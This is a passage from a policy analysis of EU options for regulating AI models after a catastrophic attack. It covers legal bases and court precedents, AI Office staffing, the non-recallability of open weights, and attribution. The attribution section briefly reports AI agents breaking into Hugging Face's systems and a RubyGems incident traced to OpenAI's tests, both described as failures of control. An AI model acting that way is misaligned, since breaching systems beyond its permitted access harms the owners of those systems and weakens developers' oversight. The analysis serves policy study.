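The EU's treaties leave national security to the member states, so the EU cannot run intelligence operations or direct the hunt for a terrorist cell. It can still regulate what companies sell, even if the danger comes from terrorists. In 2020 the Court of Justice held that EU privacy law applied when governments ordered telecoms companies to hand over data for national security purposes, because the orders imposed duties on companies.

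The division of powers causes more trouble after a rule is in force. A national intelligence service may know exactly how a model helped an attacker, but the EU treaties let a government withhold information if disclosing it would harm the country's essential security interests. The AI Office could then lack the best evidence about a model when deciding whether to restrict it.

The Court has also enforced the limits of Article 114, the single-market power on which the Act mainly rests. In 2000 it annulled a broad ban on tobacco advertising because much of the ban did nothing to help trade between countries. Later cases are more encouraging for supporters of stricter AI rules. After the Paris attacks of November 2015, the EU used the same power to tighten its rules on semi-automatic firearms. The Czech Republic argued that the law was really about crime and terrorism and that the Commission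 had not properly assessed its effects, but the Court rejected the challenge in 2019. In 2014 it had also upheld an emergency power, adopted after the financial crisis, that lets an EU agency restrict short selling (betting that a share price will fall).

An approval rule for models sold in the EU, or a limited emergency power to suspend them, would therefore probably survive a challenge to its legal basis. A rule for models that a company never intends to sell would be riskier, because it is less clear what trade the EU would be protecting. A catastrophe might strengthen the legal case, because if France and Germany reacted with different national laws on AI models, the EU could say it was removing obstacles to trade between them.

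The rule would also have to be proportionate, meaning that it must suit its aim and go no further than necessary. The Court usually defers to legislators on complex technical matters. It is stricter when a law intrudes on the privacy of millions of people, and it struck down the Data Retention Directive as disproportionate. A duty to test models before release would probably survive this test. A duty to store every customer's conversations for a year would be at serious risk of being struck down, even though such records could help investigators more than almost anything else. Checking the identity of people who want advanced help with viruses would be easier to defend because it affects far fewer customers.

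Lawsuits are unlikely to stop the EU from adopting a rule. A company usually cannot challenge an EU law directly, but it can contest a decision made against it under that law and argue that the law is invalid. The decision normally stays in force during the case unless a judge suspends it. The case could easily take two years, and by then the company would have replaced the model several times. The Commission might therefore win a judgment about a model that nobody uses any more, but the ruling would still help it in later cases.

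### Too few people to enforce the rules

Virkkunen told Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its safety unit, Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The New York Times put the safety unit at about 40 in September, and Stan's figure of 36 for the evaluation unit is probably a different count of the same team. Writing half a year before the duties on models began, when about 30 people were working on the Act, Voss wanted more than 200. The think tank Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 for general-purpose models alone by 2030, according to Lawfare. The Omnibus has given the Office more to do, including supervising AI systems whose provider also made the underlying model.

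Important posts stayed empty for a long time. The safety unit had no head from the Office's creation in June 2024 until the appointment reported in *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Applications for lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, but the Commission didn't fill the post until around the start of enforcement in August 2026. The University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office* describes Abate's field as the verification and control of systems that behave partly at random, which is related to AI safety.

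Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* attributes the office's hiring problems to low pay, slow procedures and the requirement that staff be EU citizens. Some candidates took other jobs while they waited. Britain's AI Security Institute has had fewer of these problems. The table combines Transformer's figures, most of them from 2025, with the more recent figures above and Farrell's account of British pay.

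| | EU AI Office | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | More than 140, over 40 of them in the safety unit (2026) | About 250, some 90 of them technical (August 2025) |
| Starting budget | €46.5 million | £100 million |
| Pay | About $55,000 to $120,000, with little tax | Up to double normal civil-service pay for technical experts |
| Who can apply | EU citizens | People of nearly any nationality, for many technical jobs |
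| Power over companies | Can demand access and impose fines | None |

The last row partly explains why the British institute sees so many models. According to Bertuzzi's 2026 article, OpenAI and Anthropic have preferred to test their models there because the institute has no regulatory power. Better pay would not change that preference, but the AI Office can now demand access that the British institute has to request.

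The AI Office is getting more staff and outside help, though slowly. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) offers about 40 posts during 2027, if the budget allows. The posts, some of which are for lawyers, paralegals and organisers, come with the same short contracts that Farrell criticises. McNeil reports that the Office is expanding by 38 people, who may be largely the same recruits. The Office can also draw on 60 independent experts. The Commission appointed them to its scientific panel in June, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Farrell also mentions a €9 million tender for outside evaluations of models.

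After a catastrophe, money would be the easiest part of this problem to solve. Doubling a salary of $120,000 for 100 specialists would cost only $12 million a year. But EU law fixes the Commission's pay scales, and recruitment takes months, so in the first weeks the Office would have to borrow people from its panel, national agencies and perhaps the British institute. IAPP cites a Politico report that the Office's own officials think it lacks the staff and authority to handle a major crisis. Better contracts and a standing agreement to borrow testers would have to be in place before the attack.

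### Weights that nobody can recall

Most owners bring in a recalled car with bad brakes because they want the brakes fixed. An attacker who has downloaded a model has no such reason to delete it.

New open-weight models also catch up quickly. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculates from benchmark scores that the best one is about three months behind the best closed models on the market. In cybersecurity, the gap is six to seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). Suppose a company releases a closed model with exceptional hacking skills on 1 January 2027 and offers those skills only to verified customers. If Epoch AI's estimate holds, anyone could download a model with similar skills by July or early August.

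This is a serious objection to any rule that covers only closed models, but a six-month delay is still useful. Defenders could use the closed model to find and repair software flaws before attackers have an equivalent model. The delay helps less against biological threats, because new vaccines and better detection usually take longer than six months to develop.

Large models are also hard to run at home. A model with a trillion parameters takes up 500 gigabytes even if each parameter is stored in four bits. Nvidia's H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so an attacker would need at least seven. Many attackers would rent the chips, which gives cloud companies a chance to notice the misuse. But an attacker can rent under a false name, and a smaller model may be good enough.

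Elena Kountoura, a Greek member of the Left group, told Parliament in May that models with offensive hacking abilities "must not be freely accessible without supervision". A catastrophe might persuade legislators to write this into law, and might even persuade Chinese developers to stop publishing their best weights. Either change would affect only later models. The model the attackers used would stay in circulation, so the EU would still have to repair software, screen orders for dangerous biological materials and watch for people trying to repeat the attack.

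### Showing which model the attackers used

A European Parliamentary Research Service briefing, which Uuk summarises, warns that AI lets some criminals distance themselves from their acts, which makes them harder to link to the crime. Linking the crime to a model can be just as hard. Hugging Face did not know whose agents had broken into its systems until OpenAI came forward, and researchers took four months to trace the RubyGems incident to OpenAI's tests. Both incidents were failures of control, in which the company responsible had the records and no criminal was trying to destroy them.

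After a deliberate attack, investigators would usually be unable to tell from the malware or pathogen which model had helped to design it. If the attackers had used a closed service, the provider might still have their conversations. If they had run an open-weight model on their own computer, investigators would need that computer, and the attackers might have wiped it.

Even complete records would not show how much the model had contributed. Suppose the police find 300 questions to a model about growing bacteria on a dead suspect's laptop, along with two textbooks and a degree certificate in microbiology. An uplift study of people with similar training would take weeks and would measure only how much the model helps them on average, whereas the suspect might have been unusually good at laboratory work.

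The EU can change the law without proving what role the model played. It needs much more proof to fine a provider for negligence, and victims need such proof to win compensation. Uncertainty about the model's role would therefore hinder enforcing rules more than adopting them, although it would also let every provider argue that a rival's model was to blame.

Legislators could require providers to keep conversations that their filters had flagged as possible help with weapons or serious cyberattacks, perhaps for a year. This would be much easier to defend in court than keeping everyone's conversations, and the records would often show whether a closed model had been involved. But it would miss attackers who split their work into harmless-looking questions or used downloaded models. If legislators required safeguards on every model with a certain dangerous ability, the Commission could enforce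 that rule without first establishing which of those models the attackers had used.
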